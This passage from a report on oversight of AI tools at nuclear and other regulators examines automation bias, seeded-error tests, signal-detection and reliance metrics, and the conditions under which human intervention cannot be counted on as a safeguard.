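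*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But the physicians in the CORA study always answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion. The order may therefore not matter much when the advice is usually good.

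The main drawback of judging findings from scratch is the time it takes. At two hours each, 40 findings would take a reviewer 80 hours, which would probably cancel out the time the tool saved. Stein would require it only for the findings that matter most to safety, and would give those to a qualified person who hasn't seen the AI's output. Five such findings would take ten hours. However, the agency shouldn't let the tool choose those five, since it could misclassify a serious finding.

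### Showing uncertainty

People can check more selectively if they know which outputs are doubtful. Stein wants tools to show their confidence, their assumptions, how much a result depends on its inputs, and whether the result is close to a limit.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning of this kind on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

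Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The overall score can't show whether the traffic light led physicians to reject some correct recommendations.

Suppose a tool makes 100 findings, six of them wrong, and a warning light marks four of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones. A reviewer who checked the 14 marked findings would catch four errors. If she checked 14 at random, she would catch fewer than one on average.

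The other two errors now have a green light, and the reviewer is less likely to check them than if there were no lights. Errors will get green lights more often if the rating models learned from similar text and so make similar mistakes. The agency also has to pay for several models to assess each finding, and someone has to test whether the ratings are accurate on regulatory documents, because a score that works for medical cases may be useless for pipe-break analyses.

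### Linking findings to sources

A link to the relevant passage should make a finding quicker to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. This may be why the explanations in the chest X-ray study had so little effect, since a clinician still had to interpret the X-ray to know whether the AI was right.

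Stein would link every AI finding to the requirement, standard, document or factual claim it depends on. An agency could then trace a bad source to all the findings that used it. Reviewers who check findings one at a time are unlikely to notice that several rely on the same bad source.

The CORA study shows how this can go wrong. Before making a final decision, the physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. The table includes only decisions in which exactly one of the two, the physician or CORA, had been right at first:

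| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right more often when physicians found a supportive citation (93% of questions) than when they didn't (66%), but these citations also made its wrong answers more convincing. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer. Similarly, a tool might cite an NRC approval that covers the right pump but at a lower operating pressure.

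The 35% is based on only 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally. Some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were chosen at random. If an agency's reviewers don't open the links, they trust the answers more without having checked them any further.

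### Prompts, training and forced reflection

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they accept an output, such as asking them to decide first. An on-screen reminder is a simpler example, but reminders have performed badly. In Skitka's crew experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every automated instruction had no effect on either kind of error. Telling students during training that they must verify each instruction didn't help either.

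Training that explained the two errors and how to prevent them did better. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. The training may have given them a reason to question announcements, which would not help when there was no announcement. The trial in Pakistan also suggests that training has limited benefits, since its physicians had received 20 hours of it.

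The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every cited passage before they could finish, and they still gave up correct answers. A required task might still be more effective than a reminder, but this one asked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, which may have encouraged the physicians to look for agreement. A regulator could instead ask its reviewers what evidence would show that a finding is wrong and whether they have looked for it. That would also need to be tested.

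Compulsory checks also take time and reduce goodwill. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades, though this preference doesn't prove that they caught more errors that way. A reviewer who gets the same prompt 100 times a day will probably click through it, so an agency might do better to reserve prompts for results close to a legal limit or for kinds of document that the tool reads badly.

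### Named responsibility

People may check more carefully if they will be held responsible for mistakes. Mosier and colleagues tested this by making some pilots accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

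That pattern doesn't prove that feeling responsible causes people to check, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. Stein cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues as evidence that accountability reduced both kinds of error when people had internalised it, while merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. If that is right, adding a signature box to a form won't reduce these errors much.

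Stein therefore suggests naming the person responsible for each finding and recording who exercised independent judgment and on what basis. Reviewers would document their doubts, the alternatives they considered and any disagreement with the AI. Managers would have to accept disagreement even when it delays a decision. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study likewise wanted to know exactly what their role and responsibilities were.

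This remedy is easy to introduce but can be unfair. If a reviewer has no time to check most of the findings, naming her only gives the agency someone to blame. It may also make her defensive. She could reject anything she can't personally confirm and send the applicant questions the tool had already answered correctly.

### Rejecting correct advice

In-Mind points out that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and that human overseers sometimes introduce errors into accurate outputs. It cites a 2024 medical imaging study by Gaube and colleagues, which concluded that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance.

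The CORA study fits that conclusion. Physicians were wrong at first when CORA was right in 171 decisions, and they didn't adopt the right answer in 61 of them. They gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 17 times. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right about 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%.

Under-reliance isn't necessarily the cautious choice for a regulator. A reviewer who doesn't believe a tool's correct finding that an analysis is adequate delays the applicant, and one who dismisses a correct warning that an analysis is missing may leave the plant less safe.

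Any remedy that makes people more sceptical can increase this error. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of yes-or-no findings, a reviewer who judges them first is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 findings, they agree on 74, of which 72 are right and two are wrong. They disagree on 26, and the tool is right on 18 of those.

The reviewer gets 80 right if she always keeps her own answer, 90 if she always defers to the tool, and 85 on average if she settles the disagreements by tossing a coin. She does better than the tool alone only if she settles more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly. So judging first is worth the time only if she can then go back to the documents and find out which answer was right. If she does that for all 26, she gets 98 right and misses only the two that she and the tool both got wrong.

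## How can takeover and trust be measured?

An agency must measure its reviewers' performance to know whether they settle disagreements with a tool correctly. Stein recommends that agencies monitor how people use a tool as well as how accurate it is. He proposes tracking how often reviewers accept or substantively modify its recommendations, how often and how well they document disagreements, how thoroughly they verify findings, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in periodic blind tests.

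Stein suggests that a falling modification rate or a falling score in blind tests may be an early sign of automation bias, which a measure of the tool's accuracy would miss. His indicators all concern reliance, so an agency also needs indicators of takeover and trust:

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Time from the tool's failure until a person has the task under control | Simulator logs for operators, timesheets for reviewers | Leaves out people who never succeed |
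| Takeover success | Share of failures after which people complete the task adequately in the time available | Simulator exercises, trial withdrawals of a tool | People in an exercise expect something to fail |
| Performance without AI | Quality of work done by hand, and the hours it takes | Closed cases | One case is weak evidence about the next |
| Seeded-error detection | Share of deliberately placed errors that reviewers flag | Blind tests | Placed errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
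| Acceptance and modification rates | Shares of outputs that reviewers accept unchanged or substantively change | The tool's own log | Both rates also depend on the tool's accuracy |
| Documented disagreements | Number and quality of recorded objections | Review files | Staff can record trivial objections |
| Depth of checking | Share of findings that reviewers compare with the source | Access logs, questions about signed findings | Opening a document isn't the same as reading it |
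| Trust questionnaire | Ratings of statements about the tool | Surveys | Answers may not match behaviour |

### Takeover and work without the tool

An average takeover time can make a plant look safer than it is, because it includes only the crews that regain control. Suppose ten crews face a failed controller and have 12 minutes to act. Eight regain control, after nine minutes on average, and two never do. The nine-minute average is well within the limit, but it leaves out the two crews that failed. It is better to report the share of crews that regained control within 12 minutes, along with the slowest successful time.

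Something similar may have happened in the NRC's simulator experiment with 31 novices. Watkins and colleagues compare accuracy across tasks for 29 participants but response times for only 14, probably because anyone who never responded correctly to one kind of task had no response time to average for it.

Simulator tests also tend to be small. If 18 of 20 crews succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 68% to 99%. An analyst who reports only the 90% in a safety case, without that range, overstates what the test established.

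An agency that uses closed cases to test how well reviewers work without AI needs to give each reviewer several varied cases before judging them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another.

A test in which the tool stays on may measure the tool instead of the person. Peh and colleagues call the success rate that someone could achieve by simply passing on the AI's answer the "AI floor". If people who lack the skill fall back on the AI, then:

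chance of passing = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of having the skill

Suppose the AI alone passes half the tasks and 40% of reviewers have the skill. About 70% of reviewers will pass (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), so an agency that looked only at the pass rate would greatly overestimate how many of them have the skill. A high floor, meaning a high pass rate for the AI alone, also makes a test less precise. With a floor of 50%, an agency needs about three times as many tasks to measure skill as precisely as it could with no floor.

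Peh and colleagues have tested these ideas only on simulated candidates and are developing a commercial exam based on them. But the warning about the floor follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any qualification test that lets reviewers use their chatbot.

### Acceptance, modification and depth of checking

An agency can easily count how often reviewers accept or change a tool's outputs, but the counts are hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers correct every wrong output and leave every right one alone. If the tool's accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, their modification rate falls from 10% to 5%. Stein describes such a decline as a possible warning sign, but in this example the oversight is perfect. A falling rate is worrying only if an independent check shows that the tool still makes as many mistakes as before.

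Researchers use two similar measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the tool's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements between the person and the tool in which the person then adopted the tool's answer.

For numerical outputs, such as a digital twin's forecast, researchers use the "weight of advice". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. If an engineer expects a bearing to last 8 weeks, the twin predicts 13 and the engineer settles on 12, the weight is 0.8, because the engineer has moved four of the five weeks between the two estimates. Whether the engineer was right to move that far depends on how long the bearing lasts.

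Recorded disagreements are more informative than counts because they include the reviewer's reasons. Stein wants independent auditors to examine whether these records are substantive or formulaic. An auditor could take 20 objections and check what evidence each one cites and whether the objection affected the final decision.

Depth of checking is hard to measure. An access log can record that a reviewer opened the source of a finding, and for how long, but not whether she read it. Asking her is also unreliable, since pilots in automation experiments sincerely remembered cues that had never appeared. For their exam, Peh and colleagues suggest that examiners switch off the AI after candidates submit their work, then ask short questions about it. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the work, even if the work is wrong, so examiners can distinguish a candidate who is mistaken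 from one who doesn't know what they submitted.

The closest precedent is research in which students answered questions about computer programs they had submitted. About a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose programs had passed every test. A supervisor could similarly ask a reviewer which document supports a signed finding and what would have changed the reviewer's mind. These questions take a few minutes, and a reviewer who only clicked on the link will find them hard to answer.

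### Two fractions for appropriate reliance

Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction shows whether the person was right to follow the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Ten of them used a method that counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is correct. That includes cases where a reviewer was already right before she saw the tool agree with her, so the tool made no difference to her decision.

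Another ten used two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- of the cases in which the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A reviewer who always follows the tool scores 100% on corrected mistakes and 0% on kept answers, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. An agency needs both figures because a reviewer can score 100% on either one without judging the advice.

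The physicians who used CORA, a medical assistant that cites its sources, corrected 64% of mistakes (110 of 171) and kept 65% of answers (31 of 48).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the fractions to language models and divides the rate at which people adopt right advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong has a ratio of 1. The physicians with CORA had a ratio of about 1.8 (64% ÷ 35%), so their ability to tell the two apart was limited.

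The fractions can also show when overall appropriate reliance has risen without people getting better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could explain. The explanations seem to have made people a little more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong, which raises the overall score if most of the advice is right.

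Both fractions leave out cases in which the person and the tool agreed on a wrong answer. These cases may be the most dangerous for a regulator because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look, and only an independent check can find them.

An agency can calculate the fractions only if reviewers record a judgment before seeing the tool's answer, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments. The agency also has to know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from a generative model often has no single right answer, and a summary can be accurate but leave out something a colleague would have included. An agency could still use the fractions for narrower questions, such as whether an application contains a required analysis.

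Research offers little guidance on what scores to expect from professionals, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. Thirteen of the 22 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so an agency that copied their methods could easily overlook reviewers who reject good advice.

### Asking people about trust

Questionnaires are easy to administer, but their results may have little connection with what people do. After each session in the NRC's simulator, participants filled in a standard checklist about their trust in the automation. Watkins and colleagues compared the scores with how often participants relied on the automation. The correlations for detection and response tasks ranged from −0.15 to 0.26 (1 means a perfect match and 0 means no connection), and none was statistically significant.

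The study had too few participants to prove that trust and reliance are unrelated. The researchers estimated that it had only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation of 0.3. The three trust questionnaires also correlated with different outcomes, so an agency that changed its questionnaire could get a different result from the same staff.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Even so, their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. An agency could use such a survey to find out how staff feel about a tool, but it shouldn't use one to show that staff check the tool's outputs.

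Asking for a number would be more useful. A supervisor could ask a reviewer how many of the next 100 findings of a certain kind she expects to be wrong, then compare her answer with an independent check. If she expects two and nine are wrong, she trusts the tool too much for that kind of finding. Asking separately about scanned tables and ordinary text would show whether her trust varies with the tool's reliability. This measures calibrated trust almost directly, but it doesn't show how she acts on her estimate.

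### Seeded errors and signal detection

A seeded error is an error deliberately placed among a tool's outputs to test whether users detect it. The agency knows the right answer in advance, which it rarely does in ordinary reviews. But the share of seeded errors a reviewer catches isn't enough to judge the reviewer by, since someone who flags every output will catch them all.

Signal detection theory solves this by also counting false alarms, the correct outputs that a reviewer flags. It separates how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before they object, called the criterion:

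d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling errors from correct outputs, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag anything.

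Suppose an agency gives its reviewers 200 outputs containing 20 seeded errors and repeats the test a year later with new outputs:

| | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct outputs flagged | 9 of 180 (5%) | 2 of 180 (1.1%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Criterion, c | 0.56 | 1.27 |

The reviewers now miss 12 errors instead of six. Their sensitivity has barely changed, but their criterion has more than doubled, which suggests that they have become less willing to object rather than less skilled. Retraining them to recognise errors might therefore achieve little. The agency should first find out whether deadlines or managers are discouraging objections, or whether the reviewers have come to assume that the tool is right.

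A high criterion isn't always a mistake. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In simplified form, a reviewer should flag an output if the evidence favours an error by more than this ratio:

(correct outputs ÷ errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

Both tests have nine correct outputs for every error. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 1 and the best criterion is 0. Reviewers with the same sensitivity as in the first test would then catch about 17 of the 20 errors and flag about 25 correct outputs.

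The same formula can show how bad the reviewers considered a missed error relative to a false alarm. Their actual threshold, e raised to the power of d′ × c, was about 3.4 in the first test and 13 in the second. If they knew how common errors were, they acted at first as if a missed error were 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and a year later as if it were only 0.7 times as bad. A safety regulator seems unlikely to choose the later figure on purpose. The reviewers may instead have believed that errors were rarer than they were.

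Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI advice can shift the criterion without changing overall performance. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help and others had an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

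The experiment used word puzzles, which are very different from safety analysis, and none of the participants was a professional reviewer. It still gives an agency a reason to calculate the criterion even when accuracy looks stable.

An agency has to check what each study counts as a hit before comparing their results. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a positive c means a tendency to reject the AI's advice, whereas in the invented tests above it means a tendency to let outputs through. In some tasks, Watkins and colleagues call accepting a wrong output a "false alarm", though most people would call it a miss.

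### How much a test can establish

The invented tests contain only 20 errors each, so the hit rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88% in the first test and from 19% to 64% in the second. If the reviewers' true hit rate had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap at least this large between the two tests about one time in nine.

The change in the criterion, c, is clearer than the change in d′ because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell. An approximate 95% interval for the rise in c runs from 0.2 to 1.2, so reviewers have probably become more reluctant to object. The interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.9, so the tests are only weak evidence that reviewers have kept their skill. A fall of 1 would be serious, because at a false-alarm rate of 5% it would cut the hit rate from 70% to about 32%.

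A perfect score has the same problem. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 of 30 seeded errors. If they really missed 9.5% of such errors, they would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.905 to the power of 30). So the agency can say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 9.5%. To establish a lower limit, it needs more errors:

| Miss rate the agency wants to rule out | Seeded errors needed, with none missed |
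|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If one output in ten contains a seeded error, a test with 299 errors needs almost 3,000 outputs. The test must be larger still if staff miss even one error. To rule out a 5% miss rate, the agency would then need 93 errors instead of 59.

These calculations also assume that the errors are independent. If all 30 are wrong page references, a perfect score is good evidence about page references but hardly any about missing analyses. Similarly, if one diligent reviewer received most of the errors, the score is mostly evidence about that reviewer.

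Perfect scores also prevent the agency from calculating d′, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors the reviewer could have caught. A reviewer who catches 20 of 20 errors then has a hit rate of 97.6% (20.5 ÷ 21).

### Checklists and experiments

Someone will also have to test whether overseers in other organisations are effective, for example to enforce Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

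An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is quick, and organisations already know how to do it. But Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation could pass without effective oversight. They also doubt that anyone can write a complete checklist, since it could include endless detail on, for example, the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift.

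In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the system correctly. Researchers could also compare different screens, training courses or working conditions. Such experiments provide evidence of what people do, but they take money and research expertise. A result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiment as its software and staff change.

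Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a sufficiently clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing. An auditor who checks for a stop button and finds one, for example, has no reason to order an experiment. It would be better to decide by the consequences of failure, and require organisations to run an experiment wherever safety depends on the overseer, even if their checklist results are good.

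Checklists still work for confirming that something exists, such as saved copies of source documents or a working licence for a conventional analysis code. An experiment is needed to test whether a reviewer can use that code to finish an assessment.

They also point out that, without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant and an organisation can always justify its choices in hindsight. Setting the pass mark before the test, as the NRC requires for simulator tests of control rooms, would make such justification harder. They tested neither method in their short position paper.

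### How a test can mislead

Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the tool's real mistakes. Most reviewers will notice a pressure changed from 15 to 1,500, but a real error is more likely to be a plausible number from the wrong document. Peh and colleagues chose errors that research has found common in machine-written summaries, such as statements the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content. An agency could also reuse mistakes its own tool has made, such as the answer that gave four screening questions where the nuclear industry's guidance has two.

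Asking the tool to make deliberate mistakes may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use ordinary software to insert errors after the model has replied.

When the same model was given the source along with a draft, it corrected every error in all 15 trials. If reviewers can paste an output into a second chatbot during the test, their score will partly reflect the chatbot. That is acceptable if they do the same in their normal work, but then the agency should not treat the score as evidence of what they could do alone.

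How realistic the seeded errors are also affects any estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors and find seven real ones in the same batch. If real errors are equally easy to spot, there were about ten, and three remain. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there were 14, and seven remain. An independent recheck of some outputs would show which estimate is closer.

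Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder, so an announced test shows what they can do at their best. To find out what they normally do, the agency has to hide errors in live work, at the risk that one of them will end up in a decision. Someone outside the team would need to keep a list of the errors, tell the reviewer about each one soon after she has signed the finding, and confirm that none remains before the agency decides.

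Even a secret test can change behaviour if it makes errors more common. The formula for the best threshold implies that people should object more readily when errors are frequent. The reviewers in the first invented test caught 70% of errors when one output in ten was wrong. If only one in 100 were wrong, and they had the same skill and considered missed errors and needless objections as serious as before, they would raise their threshold and catch only about 28%. Seeding many errors may therefore keep an agency's staff alert, which is useful, but their score won't apply once the seeding stops.

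Staff will also adapt if managers turn an indicator into a target. A target for the modification rate rewards changing a few words in a correct output, and a target for disagreements rewards trivial objections. If only caught errors count, the safest strategy is to flag everything, so Peh and colleagues also require candidates to leave correct content alone. They record time but don't include it in the score, because a candidate who passes on the AI's output unread will always be the fastest. An agency that rewards reviewers for finishing quickly also gives them a reason to pass on output unread.

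### Indicators for one review team

Suppose a team of five reviewers handles 40 applications a year, and its tool produces 40 outputs for each one, or 1,600 in all. The agency could measure the team's oversight with a modest programme:

- Someone outside the team seeds 60 errors a year among the outputs and counts false alarms.
- A specialist who hasn't seen the reviewers' decisions rechecks 100 outputs chosen at random.
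- The reviewers judge five safety-critical findings in each application before they see the tool's answers.
- Each reviewer does one section of a closed case by hand.
- A supervisor asks reviewers to explain a few findings they have signed, and to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

The programme takes 860 hours a year if each seeded error takes one hour to prepare and remove, each recheck or first judgment takes two hours, and each closed section takes 40 hours. That is about 11% of the team's time if the reviewers work 1,600 hours each a year and the agency includes the outsiders' hours. Almost half of the 860 hours are spent judging findings first, which Stein recommends anyway for findings that matter most to safety.

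The agency should set its warning levels before it sees any results. If the team has been catching 80% of seeded errors, it can expect to catch 48 of 60. If its detection rate hasn't changed, it would catch 42 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so 42 is a reasonable warning level. If the true rate fell to 60%, this level would trigger a warning about 19 times in 20, but if the rate fell to 70%, it would do so only a little more than half the time. A year without a warning therefore doesn't rule out a decline in detection.

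The figures on appropriate reliance will be less certain. If the tool and the reviewers are as accurate as in the earlier example (90% and 80%), 200 findings will include about 36 in which only the tool is right and 16 in which only the reviewer is right. If reviewers keep their answer in 12 of those 16, the true share of correct answers they keep could be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The team would learn more from discussing the four cases in which reviewers gave up a correct answer than from the percentage.

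When an indicator gets worse, a general warning to be more careful is the easiest response but probably not a good one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with three interventions against over-reliance on language models. All three reduced it in at least some settings, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. The paper concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and that making a tool less convenient can reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. More specific responses have a better chance:

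| Indicator | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The team catches 42 or fewer of 60 | If false alarms have fallen too, look for pressure not to object. If they haven't, retrain staff on the kinds of error they missed |
| Modification rate | It falls, but the recheck finds as many errors in the tool's outputs as before | Recheck recently accepted outputs of the same kind, and give reviewers fewer outputs to handle |
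| Appropriate reliance | Reviewers abandon more right answers, or reject more right advice | Go through those cases together, and ask reviewers to name the evidence behind each choice |
| Explanations of signed findings | A reviewer can't say what a safety-critical finding rests on | Reopen the finding and check whether she had enough time for it |
| Work by hand | It takes a quarter longer than the agency's backup plan assumes, or misses a serious problem | Schedule more practice and revise the plan |
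| Expected errors | Reviewers expect two wrong outputs in 100, and the recheck finds eight | Show them the recheck results for each kind of document |

Managers shouldn't use these results to rank individuals. Each reviewer would see only about 12 seeded errors a year, and someone who caught ten of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 52% to 98%. A ranking would mostly reflect luck and give staff a reason to hunt for seeded errors instead of checking the application.

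## When should a regulator not count on human intervention?

If reviewers still miss too many seeded errors after getting more training and more time, the regulator has to ask how far to count human oversight as a safeguard. Nuclear engineers discuss this in terms of credit. A safety case takes credit for an operator's action if its safety claim would fail without that action.

Critics give three reasons for not relying much on a human overseer: the person can't act in time, can't tell a wrong output from a right one, or makes decisions worse by overriding the tool. Each reason holds only in some conditions, so a regulator has to check whether those conditions apply to the use it is assessing.

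### Too little time

A regulator can't count on human intervention when the harm becomes irreversible before a person could finish responding. Trained crews can take minutes to understand a failure, so they can't back up a function that has to work within seconds. But if an AI agent wrongly moves a pump's maintenance to next spring, a planner has months to move it back.

A high volume of decisions can make human intervention unreliable, just as high speed can. If an agent makes 10,000 small decisions a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes about 167 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people.

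*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is research by Adelard, a safety consultancy, for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. It considers the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear work to be a human in the loop, who approves all or the most important decisions. But it warns that this arrangement may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. People who supervise a highly autonomous system may be able to do little more than read its logs and audit it afterwards, which could prevent an accident only from happening again.

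Reviewers seldom face such limits, because the agency can postpone its decision.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Extra time doesn't help someone who can't recognise a mistake. Adelard points out that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no sign of being wrong. Adelard therefore expects people who take responsibility for an AI's output in nuclear work to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

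Human intervention is hard to rely on where AI has most to offer. Adelard sees the greatest potential in tasks that neither people nor conventional software can do in practice, such as predicting failures from very large datasets. If nobody else can produce the answer, errors in it are also hard to detect. Bye questions whether there can be human oversight without human insight.

Participants in the first cycle of RegLab concluded that explainability, which developers often offer as the remedy, is insufficient by itself where the safety implications are high (NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). RegLab is an international project in which regulators, plant owners and developers work through hypothetical cases together. The case in this cycle was an AI system that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant's data in real time. The participants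 still considered it fundamental to have defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause harm. They also wanted AI systems to justify their outputs in a form that people can quantify and audit.

Experts made this judgment about an invented case, not from an experiment, but it fits the chest X-ray study, in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Adelard goes further, arguing that current AI can't meaningfully explain its outputs because its behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than a model of how the plant works. Adelard also warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability or using it to calculate reliability.

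People can oversee an AI system much better when its answers are easier to check than to produce. The system might propose 1,000 designs for a heat exchanger, of which 990 are useless. That doesn't matter if a conventional program can reliably identify the good ones.

What an AI tool shows people also affects how much they trust it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

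### Overrides that make decisions worse

Someone who knows the subject and has time to check may still reject correct advice. The best summary of the evidence in 2024 was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, though 0.64 better than people alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how most regulators intend to use these tools.

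The average hides a large difference. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface, and an AI that was right 73% of the time, for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
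| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the hotel review task, participants were barely better than chance and overruled the AI when it was right.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the problem was fading. Newer evidence suggests that it persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons,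 because few researchers had measured the AI by itself.

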